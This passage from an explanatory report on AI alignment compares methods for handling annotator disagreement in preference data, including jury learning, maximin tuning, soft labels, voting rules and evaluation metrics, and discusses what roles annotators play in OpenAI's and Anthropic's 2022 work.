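An annotator-conditioned model can mistake slips for preferences, especially when it has few choices to learn from. In the weaker version of the length example, where people choose their preferred length 60% of the time, most of a person's four choices would match the wrong group 18% of the time, and the choices would be evenly split 35% of the time. A model that treated every choice as a true preference would often give people the opposite of what they want.

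Developers can limit this by keeping each person's predictions close to the shared model until there is enough evidence to change them, as the second term in VPL's loss does. When Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of the simulated users' answers at random, VPL still predicted the users' choices better than the pooled model did. When they flipped half, the answers contained no information about the user, and the two models were equally accurate.

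Annotators' inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. If 11% of recorded choices are slips, as in the earlier example with 80% test-retest consistency, even a model that correctly predicted every annotator's true preference would match only 89% of the recorded choices. Without test-retest results, a developer cannot tell how much of a model's error a better model could remove.

A model can also learn an annotator's consistent mistake. If an annotator always misreads "helpful" as "polite", the model may accurately predict their future choices without learning what they would want from a chatbot.

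## Who should decide when the predicted annotators disagree?

A model that predicts each annotator's judgment will often predict disagreement, and the developer still needs a way to decide. In jury learning, the designer specifies whose predicted judgments count and in what proportion. When community moderators designed juries for judging online comments, the juries' decisions differed from an ordinary classifier's about 14% of the time. Other rules protect the group that a model serves worst, count votes differently, or avoid a single verdict. Different rules can lead to different responses from the same predictions, so a developer has to justify the rule as well as the model.

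### How jury learning reaches a verdict

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Jury Learning* and tested it on toxicity ratings of social media comments, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The dataset has 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. Each annotator rated at least 20 comments and gave their gender, race, political affiliation and other details. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators disagree about a comment 35.9% of the time.

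The model predicts each annotator's rating from three kinds of embedding:

- A content embedding represents the comment. It comes from a language model trained on tweets, so the method can handle comments that nobody has rated.
- Group embeddings represent traits such as gender and race, and draw on the ratings of everyone who shares the trait.
- An annotator embedding represents how one person differs from others in the same groups.

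The model combines the three with a network designed for recommender systems, which predict things like whether a viewer will enjoy a film. Some of the network's layers multiply features together, so the model can learn, for example, that people who consider religion important react differently to comments about religion.

The predictions become a verdict in four steps:

1. The designer describes who should fill each seat on a jury, usually of twelve. One seat might go to a Black woman and another to any conservative.
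2. The program randomly draws annotators who fit the descriptions and predicts their ratings.
3. It averages the twelve ratings.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages. The comment counts as toxic if this median is at least 1.

A distributional model might predict that 40% of people would call a comment toxic. Jury learning also shows who those people are. If most of them belong to the group that the comment insults, the designer can give that group half of the seats. This overrides the predicted split, but the seat allocation records that decision. The designer can also vary the allocation by subject, for example by giving women more seats when a comment concerns women's rights.

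### How accurate are the predicted jurors?

Gordon and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction per comment. The errors below are average differences between the predicted and real ratings, in points on the 0-to-4 scale.

| Rating to predict | Ordinary classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, full test set | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| One annotator, White annotators only | 0.87 | 0.60 |
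| One annotator, Black annotators only | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| One annotator, drawn for the moderators' juries | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Average of ten annotators | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The ordinary classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators than for White ones, and jury learning nearly closed the gap. The last row covers 550 comments that ten people had rated. Jury learning had an advantage there because it used information about who those ten people were, so the result does not show that it would better predict the whole population's average rating.

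Most of the improvement came from information about individual annotators. A version of the model without annotator identities had an error of 0.81, so group traits accounted for less than a third of the gain. Annotator IDs did not help Fleisig and colleagues' model, perhaps because it received them as text, whereas jury learning trains an embedding for each annotator.

The embedding may partly learn how strict each annotator is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each annotator made individual predictions far more accurate. An annotator who rates every response one point lower than other people still prefers the same responses, so the gains on toxicity ratings may overstate what the method could achieve with preference comparisons.

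### What the moderators' juries changed

Eighteen moderators of communities on platforms such as Discord and Reddit each designed a twelve-person jury, and the researchers could analyse sixteen of the juries. In the original data, 74% of annotators were White. Compared with that data, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave more seats to the groups that the sample comments targeted.

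On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

This comparison changes the model and the jury at once. Jury learning is more accurate than the ordinary classifier and might have reversed some decisions even with a jury that matched the original annotators. The study doesn't report results for such a jury, so we can't tell how much of the 13.6% came from the moderators' choice of jurors.

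### From toxic comments to chatbot responses

Later research has used jury learning mainly as a benchmark for newer models. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that its model predicted ratings as well as or better than jury learning and trained about twice as fast. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses "jury" differently, to mean a system that grades generated text automatically, without seats for particular groups of people.

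In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) sketch how a similar method could choose a chatbot's reply. The language model would write many candidate responses, a second model would predict how a representative set of people would rate each one, and a voting rule would pick the winner. With 20 responses and 100 simulated people, this takes 2,000 predictions per prompt. Developers could instead combine the predicted ratings into a reward during training, so that the finished chatbot needs no simulated vote.

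Both designs depend on predicting individual preferences, which is difficult. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models one to eight examples of a person's judgments and asked them to predict that person's other judgments about which responses were less harmful. The models did not do significantly better than always guessing the label that the person chose most often.

### One question, three winners

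Even perfect predictions would not settle which response to give. Suppose a user with high blood pressure asks whether they can take ibuprofen, two-thirds of the annotators are healthy, and one-third have high blood pressure themselves. These are invented predictions of how each group would rate three responses from 0 to 10:

| Response | Healthy annotators | Annotators with high blood pressure |
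|---|---|---|
| A: full explanation of the risks | 8 | 3 |
| B: three sentences, advising the user to ask a pharmacist | 2 | 9 |
| C: short answer followed by the main risks | 6 | 6 |

A majority vote picks A, the first choice of two-thirds of the annotators. Maximin, the rule that maximizes the lowest group rating, picks C, because neither group rates it below 6. A jury with nine of its twelve seats for people with high blood pressure picks B, which averages 7.25, compared with 6 for C and 4.25 for A.

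Each choice is defensible. The majority vote treats every annotator equally, maximin avoids a response that one group dislikes, and the jury gives more weight to people in the same position as the user. If the developer had already chosen patients as the reference evaluator, the jury would be the closest match.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to tuning language models. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During tuning, it finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

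The researchers first showed why a pooled reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. They had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the pooled model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times the size of the other, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

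They then tuned language models for three such populations. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the minority's preferences, chose the tuned model's response over the original model's:

| Reward model used for tuning | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with a majority ten times larger | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Pooled, with equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
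| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have used data with equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The gains over that row are 2 to 8 percentage points, but they could be due to chance because the test had only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 14 points. Balancing the data may provide much of the benefit with less compute. *MPO* (2025) also notes that MaxMin-RLHF can be unstable in training and takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models.

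It is also hard to tell which group is worst off, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. We could subtract 5 from every score for the annotators with high blood pressure without changing their predicted choices, but maximin would then pick B instead of C. The jury's choice would stay the same, because the subtraction lowers every response's average by the same amount. A developer who uses maximin therefore needs a common starting point for the groups' scores, such as each group's average score for the untuned model.

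*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing losses instead of scores. Its method extends direct preference optimization and includes the annotator's group in each prompt. It gives more weight to groups with a higher accumulated loss, so their examples change the model more.

But a high loss can also come from careless annotators. The average Bradley-Terry loss on new pairs can't fall below 0.69 for a group that chooses at random, but it can reach 0.33 for a group whose choices are 90% predictable. The method would keep giving more weight to the random group, even though there is no preference to learn.

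Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. However, they treated each country's most popular answer to a question as the preferred one, which discarded minority opinions within the country. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst-off group can reduce average performance, and offer a setting that balances the two.

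### Can a better voting rule settle it?

Social choice theory offers many voting rules, but they can give different results for the same rankings. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three responses. Four rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second place | C, B, A |
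| Instant runoff | Remove the response with the fewest first places, then transfer those votes | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Compare responses in pairs and, if the majorities form a cycle, drop the narrowest one | B, C, A |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. No response beats both of the others, so choosing any single winner overrules a majority.

A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing responses at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. For the 23 people, the lottery would give B a 64% chance, A 27% and C 9%. Nash learning from human feedback is designed to reach the same result when there is no limit on tuning. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks that response, so the minority in an ordinary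 60/40 split isn't protected.

The available data also limit which rules a developer can use. With one comparison per annotator, a 50/50 split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population have strong, opposite preferences. A developer needs to distinguish these cases to apply a rule that protects people from responses they strongly dislike. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary.

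Some aggregation rules are easier to manipulate than others. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate a response 6 and a third honestly rates it 3, for an average of 5. The third person can lower the average to 4 by entering 0, but the median stays at 6. Jury learning takes the median across juries but the average within each one, so extreme ratings from real annotators could still affect its verdicts through the predictions trained on them.

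### Doing without a single verdict

A chatbot doesn't always have to choose one view. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three alternatives in 2024, and Halpern and colleagues describe ways to put them into practice:

- **Show several views.** The response presents a range of reasonable answers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule with several winners and listing them in one reply.
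- **Steer to one view.** The system chooses the response that best fits the preference a user has stated.
- **Match the population.** The system varies its answers so that each view appears about as often as people hold it.

Choosing replies at random, in proportion to how many users prefer each one, represents minority views over many conversations but can satisfy fewer users. If 60% of users prefer a warm reply and 40% a blunt one, always giving the warm reply satisfies 60% of them, while choosing at random in those proportions satisfies 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²). Random variation makes more sense for creative writing, where users may want different ideas each time, than for medical advice.

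Steering could satisfy nearly everyone if the system knows what each person wants. But Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Showing several views avoids this but makes the answer longer, which the annotators who prefer short responses may dislike.

None of these options works when the system must take one action. A moderation system has to leave a comment up or remove it.

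### Could the designer pick a convenient jury?

In the ibuprofen example, a designer who sees the verdicts before choosing the jury can get whichever of the three responses they prefer by changing the number of seats for people with high blood pressure. A wins with up to four seats, C with five or six, and B with seven or more.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could exclude an affected group from the jury, and that a company could blame the jury for a decision the company itself should defend. Their software can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. They intended this tool to show how much a decision depends on the jury, but a designer could also use it to find a jury that gives the verdict they want.

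Someone also has this power with an ordinary classifier, because they decide whose labels to collect and how to combine them. The 74% White "jury" in the toxicity data was also a choice, though nobody had to disclose it. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the composition of each jury and letting outsiders test alternatives. A designer could also commit to a composition before seeing any verdicts, which would make it harder to pick a jury for the verdict it gives.

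### Does a seat represent a view?

Giving a group more seats helps only if its members tend to share the relevant view. As we saw, annotators' group traits explained much less about their toxicity ratings than who the individual annotator was. A seat for a conservative, for example, could go to someone who disagrees with most conservatives about the comment being rated.

Repeated sampling makes the verdict more stable but doesn't solve this problem. Over 100 juries, the ratings of unusual group members largely average out, so the verdict is close to what we would get if each juror gave their group's average rating, and a minority within the group again loses its influence. Gordon and colleagues recognize that the final verdict can hide differences within groups, and their interface shows how each juror compares with others in the group.

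Defining seats more narrowly can describe people better, but there may be too few annotators to fill them. The test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men among 11,262 annotators. The researchers had to leave out about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions because too few annotators in the dataset matched them.

Designers could instead fill seats according to how annotators have judged earlier items. For example, they could reserve seats for people who usually prefer short chatbot responses. This would represent the relevant preference more directly but would be harder to explain to the public.

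### Twelve jurors, one model

The predicted jurors are not independent, because one model predicts all of them. If the model fails to detect sarcasm in a comment, its predictions for every juror may be wrong in the same direction. Gordon and colleagues note that taking the median protects against errors about a few jurors but is less effective when an error affects most of them.

Their results give a rough estimate of how much error the jurors share. The average error for one annotator was 0.61. If the errors were independent, averaging ten predictions would reduce this to about 0.19, but the actual error was 0.27. If errors follow a bell curve and are typical on these comments, even a very large jury would be off by about 0.20.

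Adding predicted jurors therefore can't replace checking the model against real people. A developer should also check each group separately, since an error that affects only one group might barely change the overall average.

### Can simulated people make a decision legitimate?

A real jury hears the case and discusses it before reaching a verdict. In jury learning, a model predicts how each annotator would label a comment that the annotators never see, so they can't explain their views, change their minds or object to a wrong prediction. They also don't have the kind of discussion that brought OpenAI's researchers much closer to agreement on summaries.

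Coyne argues that a group of annotators could have some authority over a model's behaviour if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by its judgments. A jury whose seats the designer has chosen does not automatically meet the first condition, and it fails the second if the designer can change the jury whenever the verdict is inconvenient.

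Simulated juries can still help real people decide. Gordon and colleagues describe a scenario in which members of an online community agree on a jury, test it privately, and then use its predictions to choose which comments human moderators should review first.

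## How do the methods compare when there is no agreed answer?

Methods that keep disagreement are better at predicting how annotators will split than methods that train on a majority label, but they score little higher on the usual test, which is accuracy against the majority label. This accuracy is the share of pairs on which a model favours the response that most annotators chose, so recognizing that people are divided does not raise a model's score.

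### Two correct predictions

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. One model predicts that 60% will choose A, and another predicts 99%. Both are correct by the majority label, because both predict that most annotators will choose A.

Cross-entropy separates them by comparing the prediction with the soft label. If s is the share of annotators who chose A and q is the predicted share, then

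cross-entropy = -s × log(q) - (1 - s) × log(1 - q)

Lower values are better. Manhattan distance is simpler, and adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares for each option.

| Predicted share for A | Correct by majority label? | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Nearly all of the 1.85 comes from the 40% who chose B, which the model gave a 1% chance. A prediction of 45% for A is much closer to the actual 60%, but it fails the accuracy test that the 99% prediction passes.

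Counting winners can also exaggerate the differences between responses. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, response A won about four times as many prompts as response C, but most participants accepted A on 79 prompts and C on 73.

### Measuring the distance to a split

The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.67 for a pair that annotators split 60/40 and 0 for a unanimous one, so an equally good model scores worse on a more divided dataset. Subtracting the lowest possible value leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for the 60/40 pair is 0 for the 60% prediction and 1.18 for the 99% one.

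*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on soft labels because a classifier already outputs probabilities, and the split among annotators estimates those probabilities better than any one person's vote. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) supports this argument, reporting a divergence of 0.356 from the annotators' split after training on soft labels, compared with 0.575 after training on majority votes.

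Graded ratings need a measure that accounts for how far apart the grades are. If everyone rates a response 5, predicting that everyone will choose 4 is a smaller mistake than predicting 1, but the Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual ratings is 2 in both cases. Wasserstein distance takes the share of ratings that would have to move and multiplies it by how far they would move, which gives 1 for the prediction of 4 and 4 for the prediction of 1.

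All these measures treat the recorded split as the truth, although it may come from only a few people. If 60% of a large population would choose A and five annotators drawn at random from it judge the pair, a model that correctly predicts 60% will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the recorded split. With 50 annotators this falls to about 0.11. Researchers can still compare two models on the same items, but a large distance does not by itself show that a model is bad.

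### Errors for each person and group

A model can predict the split correctly and still be wrong about who cast which vote. Suppose six of ten annotators choose A and four choose B. A model also predicts six votes for A and four for B, but assigns all four B votes to annotators who chose A. Its distance to the soft label is zero, but it is wrong about eight of the ten annotators. Error per annotator counts these mistakes by comparing each person's predicted judgment with the real one.

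An average over annotators can hide a high error rate in one group. If a model mispredicts 10% of choices in a group that makes up 80% of annotators, and 60% of choices in the remaining group, its average error is 20% but its worst-group error is 60%. Worst-group error depends on which groups the researchers check, and it is imprecise when a group is small.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes jury-pluralistic benchmarks, which model diverse people's ratings instead of assuming one right answer. Someone still has to choose whose ratings the benchmark includes.

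### Comparisons that change only the method

To isolate the effect of a method, researchers need to compare methods using the same judgments and the same base model (the language model they start from). Zhang and colleagues did this when they showed that distributional models detect diverging pairs better than Bradley-Terry models. Two existing reward models also failed to detect these pairs, despite their size (27 and 70 billion parameters).

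Muhumuza and colleagues' comparison of majority and soft labels is also well controlled, because their hate-speech classifiers used the same base model and main settings. The classifier that predicted individual annotators' labels used slightly different data, because it covered only annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts.

The comparison by Fang and colleagues is less clean, because their best method also received extra quality labels.

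### Does keeping every rating reduce toxicity?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement. In the United States and Germany, 1,095 participants each rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They used a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Participants' ratings of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases.

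The researchers then used direct preference optimization to tune seven base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' responses from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic).

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | -0.242 |
| Average them and round to the nearest grade | -0.229 |
| Take the most common rating, breaking ties at random | -0.158 |
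| Take one person's rating | -0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | -0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But the methods used different amounts of training data, even though they shared the same base models and original ratings. Keeping all 5,475 toxicity ratings of the 1,761 responses supplied about three times as many judgments as keeping one per response. Keeping only unanimous cases discarded roughly 85% of the responses, which could explain why that method did poorly.

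Averaging is a better comparison for voting because both leave one rating per response. It did almost as well as keeping every rating, so most of the advantage over voting did not depend on keeping each person's rating. Majority voting also suits this dataset poorly. If three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5, no rating has a majority and the rule picks one at random. This may happen often with about three ratings per response on a five-point scale, which would explain why voting did little better than using one person's rating.

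The rating scale mattered less. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the three-point scale and 0.198 with the two-point scale. The researchers made the coarser scales by merging the original ratings, and the two-point version dropped neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

How the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Models tuned on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models tuned on men's, while keeping every rating beat majority voting by 0.084. People of the same gender also disagreed considerably with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 for both women and men.

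In a separate test of training methods, the researchers combined the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings. Direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that rewards responses for scoring above their group's average, reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. The two datasets were the same size.

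These results show which choices made the models less toxic as scored by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses. They do not measure how well the tuned models reflect the participants' different views, and a model could become less toxic while moving further from what a minority wanted.

### The Learning with Disagreements competition

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), directly tested how well systems predict disagreement. Fifteen teams took part in its two tasks, which were to predict the soft label for each item and to predict each annotator's label. For soft labels, the organisers replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for graded scales, because earlier research had found that cross-entropy can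 behave counterintuitively.

The table shows the errors in predicting individual annotators' labels. For graded scales, the error is the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the scale's range. The baseline always predicts the most common label.

| What annotators judged | Annotators and items | Best team's error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in social media replies, yes or no | 506 people, 18,778 items | 28.9% (Opt-ICL) | 31.6% |
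| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 872 people, 7,036 items | 15.6% (Opt-ICL) | 23.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from -5 to 5 | 4 people, 500 items | 8.0% (twinhter) | 36.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 people, 500 items | 12.4% (twinhter) | 34.5% |

Opt-ICL ranked first overall on both tasks. Its developers tuned a language model on each dataset and then put as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible in its prompt. Those examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made little difference. DeMeVa, which came second, used ten examples per annotator.

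The three highest-ranked systems predicted each annotator's label and then combined the predictions into a soft label. Part of their advantage may come from using information about who judged each test item. With about five annotators per item, a system that can predict those five people's labels can match the recorded split more closely than one that correctly predicts the whole population's split.

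Gains were small where there were many annotators. On the irony dataset, Opt-ICL's error rate was only 2.7 percentage points lower than the baseline's, and no other team predicted individuals' labels significantly better than the baseline. Gains were larger on the two datasets in which the same four people labelled nearly everything and explained their labels. The leading systems used those explanations, but a developer predicting a judgment nobody has made yet would have no explanation to use.

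The competition gave every team the same data but let teams choose their base models. Opt-ICL's developers also trained on more than 40 other datasets, while twinhter used the much smaller BERT. The rankings therefore compare whole systems. All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well a system would predict a new person's annotations. None of the datasets asked people to choose between chatbot responses.

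### What personalization can cost

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three preference datasets, mostly using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the base model. When users strongly disagreed, the methods' performance differed by up to 36%. A separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline, and a model that learned shared and individual preferences together improved on it by up to 6%.

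Only one of the datasets contained real people's choices, which came from the five annotators who had judged the most pairs in OpenAI's summarization data. Each of them agreed with the majority label 81–87% of the time, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would already be right about most of their judgments. Personalization can also reduce performance on tasks that do not depend on taste. Dong and colleagues found declines of up to 20% on RewardBench's safety and reasoning tests. A developer should therefore test a personalized reward model separately on questions with right answers, because better predictions of individual taste could hide a decline on those questions.

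### Language models as judges

Many benchmarks use a language model to compare two responses and name a winner or a tie. When Zhang and colleagues tested such a judge on MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed. The gap was larger on HelpSteer2, at 57.3% and 64.6%. Naming a winner can be reasonable if most annotators prefer one response, but the judge also favoured particular ways of handling disagreement. In MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and one response complied while the other refused, it chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On unclear prompts, responses that covered several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked for clarification. Such benchmarks can therefore penalize a system for refusing or asking for clarification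 when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on examples where annotators largely agree.

### The methods side by side

The evidence in this table comes from different datasets and measures, so the numbers in one row cannot be compared with those in another.

| Method | Data required | What it keeps | Decision that remains | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
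| Majority label | Several judgments per pair | The more popular response | Whether the minority made a mistake | Votes of three could raise agreement on OpenAI's summaries from 72% to 77% (Gooding and Mansoor) |
| Soft label | Several judgments per pair, and more to measure small minorities | The size of the split | Which response to give, and whether dissent is error | Divergence from annotators' split of 0.356, compared with 0.575 for majority votes (*Same Target, Different Basins*) |
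| Pooled Bradley-Terry | One judgment per pair is enough | One score per response | Which pairs to compare, and whether the Borda winner is the right one | Proof that the ranking follows the Borda count under idealised conditions (Siththaranjan and colleagues) |
| Distributional | Comparisons, preferably with graded answers from several people | An estimated spread of scores | Whether to ask, abstain or avoid risk when the spread is wide | Better detection of diverging pairs with the same data, base model and accuracy (Zhang and colleagues) |
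| Annotator-conditioned | Traits or past judgments for each person, sometimes over 1,000 | Each person's predicted judgment | Whose prediction to follow when one answer must serve everyone | First place in both competition tasks (Leonardelli and colleagues), but almost no gain from individual tastes on Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) |
| Jury learning | Annotators' identities and traits, with at least 20 ratings each in the original study | Each juror's predicted judgment and group | Who gets a seat, and how to combine the jurors' judgments | Error of 0.61 points for one annotator, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier (Gordon and colleagues) |

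## Is disagreement noise, or information about whose judgment counts?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to fast for five days before a wedding. The response gives a day-by-day plan and lists warning signs that mean the user should stop. Five annotators judge whether the response is harmful. Three say it is and two say it isn't.

When five annotators split three to two, the two dissenters may have made a mistake, or they may hold a view that the developer needs to know about. The developer can't tell which from the vote alone, because the answer depends on why these five people were asked. Coyne describes three roles for annotators: they can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Evidence can be about either a fact or a population's views, so there are four ways to read the same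 vote.

| Annotators' role | A question that fits the role | Reference evaluator | What the two dissenters show | Is agreement a sign of quality? | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Does this response break our policy? | The designers | Someone misapplied the policy, or the policy is unclear | Yes, especially agreement with the designers | One label, which the designers can overrule |
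| Give evidence about a fact | Given what you know, could this plan injure someone? | People competent to check the fact | Someone is wrong, possibly the majority | Yes, if annotators judge independently | Usually one label, from people with relevant expertise |
| Give evidence about a population's views | Do you find this response harmful? | The population | A sizeable minority may disagree | No | Keep the share who chose each answer |
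| Exercise authority | Should the chatbot be able to give this response? | The public, through its representatives | They lost a vote, but they aren't wrong | No | A fair rule, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

### What the two dissenters show

If annotators stand in for the designers, the right answer is whatever the designers would have decided. Suppose each of five annotators independently matches the designers 75% of the time, and the designers are equally likely to find a response harmful or harmless. In a 3–2 vote for "harmful", two votes on each side cancel, so the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as a single annotator. A unanimous vote would be right 99.6% of the time. The designers can settle the 3–2 case by reading the response themselves, and Coyne argues that they then have no reason to defer to the annotators.

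The same arithmetic applies to a question of fact, such as whether the plan could injure someone with a particular illness. But the designers can't overrule the annotators just because they disagree with them, since the annotators may know more. If both dissenters are doctors and the other three annotators are guessing, the developer should probably side with the doctors.

In a survey of opinions, the vote is an estimate of the share of the population that finds the response harmful. If the developer chose the five people at random, the best guess is 60%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Neither group of annotators is wrong, and a majority label would discard the estimate the developer wanted.

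The votes of annotators with authority give the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees with them. These annotators aren't estimating anything. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win others. If five people voted independently and at random, each would be in the majority about 69% of the time. If the same two people always voted together against the other three, they would never be in the majority, and the developer would need another reason to expect them to accept the results.

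Some of these roles conflict. A developer can't remove annotators who disagree with its staff and then claim that the rest represent the public, because authority requires independence from the designers. Evidence and authority can go together, though. People may accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be accurate and because the jurors were chosen at random. Designers can also decide that the model should follow the community's view of harm. Annotators who extend that decision should report the community's view rather than guess at the designers' personal opinions.

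### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022

Annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT came close to applying the designers' judgment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers write that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. When hiring annotators, they compared candidates' judgments with their own and used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, both for flagging sensitive text and for comparing responses.

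Coyne quotes the researchers to support this reading, but in the same passage they write that the model also learned from annotators' preferences and, through the prompts in the dataset, from what OpenAI's customers found valuable. They do not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They also suggest giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text affects that group disproportionately, which goes beyond copying the designers' judgment.

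Their instructions changed during the project. Annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who preferred the fasting plan to a refusal might therefore have followed the training instructions but broken the evaluation instructions.

According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, although it told them that lying isn't helpful. Researchers spot-checked the crowdworkers' writing instead of filtering them by agreement, conjecturing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its responses. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd"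 would be about as good an investment as a smaller dataset with more checking.

Coyne classifies Anthropic's approach as gathering evidence, but it is less clear what the evidence was about. Anthropic chose people for their judgment, which suits a question of fact, but let them all define "harmful" for themselves, which suits a survey of opinions. It would have been a weak survey, since about 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed their work.

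Neither paper shows how these companies collect judgments today. Anthropic guides Claude's tuning with a constitution, which resembles extending the designers' judgment because the company has adopted a written standard. But that standard alone does not determine what Anthropic asks its crowdworkers or how it would treat a 3–2 vote.

### Applying a rule or recording a view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) recommends that developers decide in advance whether they want annotators' own views. In descriptive annotation, people report what they think, while in prescriptive annotation they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, and a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

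The researchers tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
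| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given a short definition agreed with each other about as little as those giving their personal views. The two groups also showed no systematic difference in which posts divided them, which suggests that annotators with only a short definition fell back on their own opinions. A preference dataset with brief instructions may have the same problem, with labels that are neither based on one consistently applied rule nor collected through a proper survey of opinions.

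The detailed guidelines made annotators much more consistent, but, as in UCLA's project on television violence, agreement does not show that the rule was good. The experiment also covers only one topic, and it may be harder to write a rule for a chatbot that has to answer questions on any topic.

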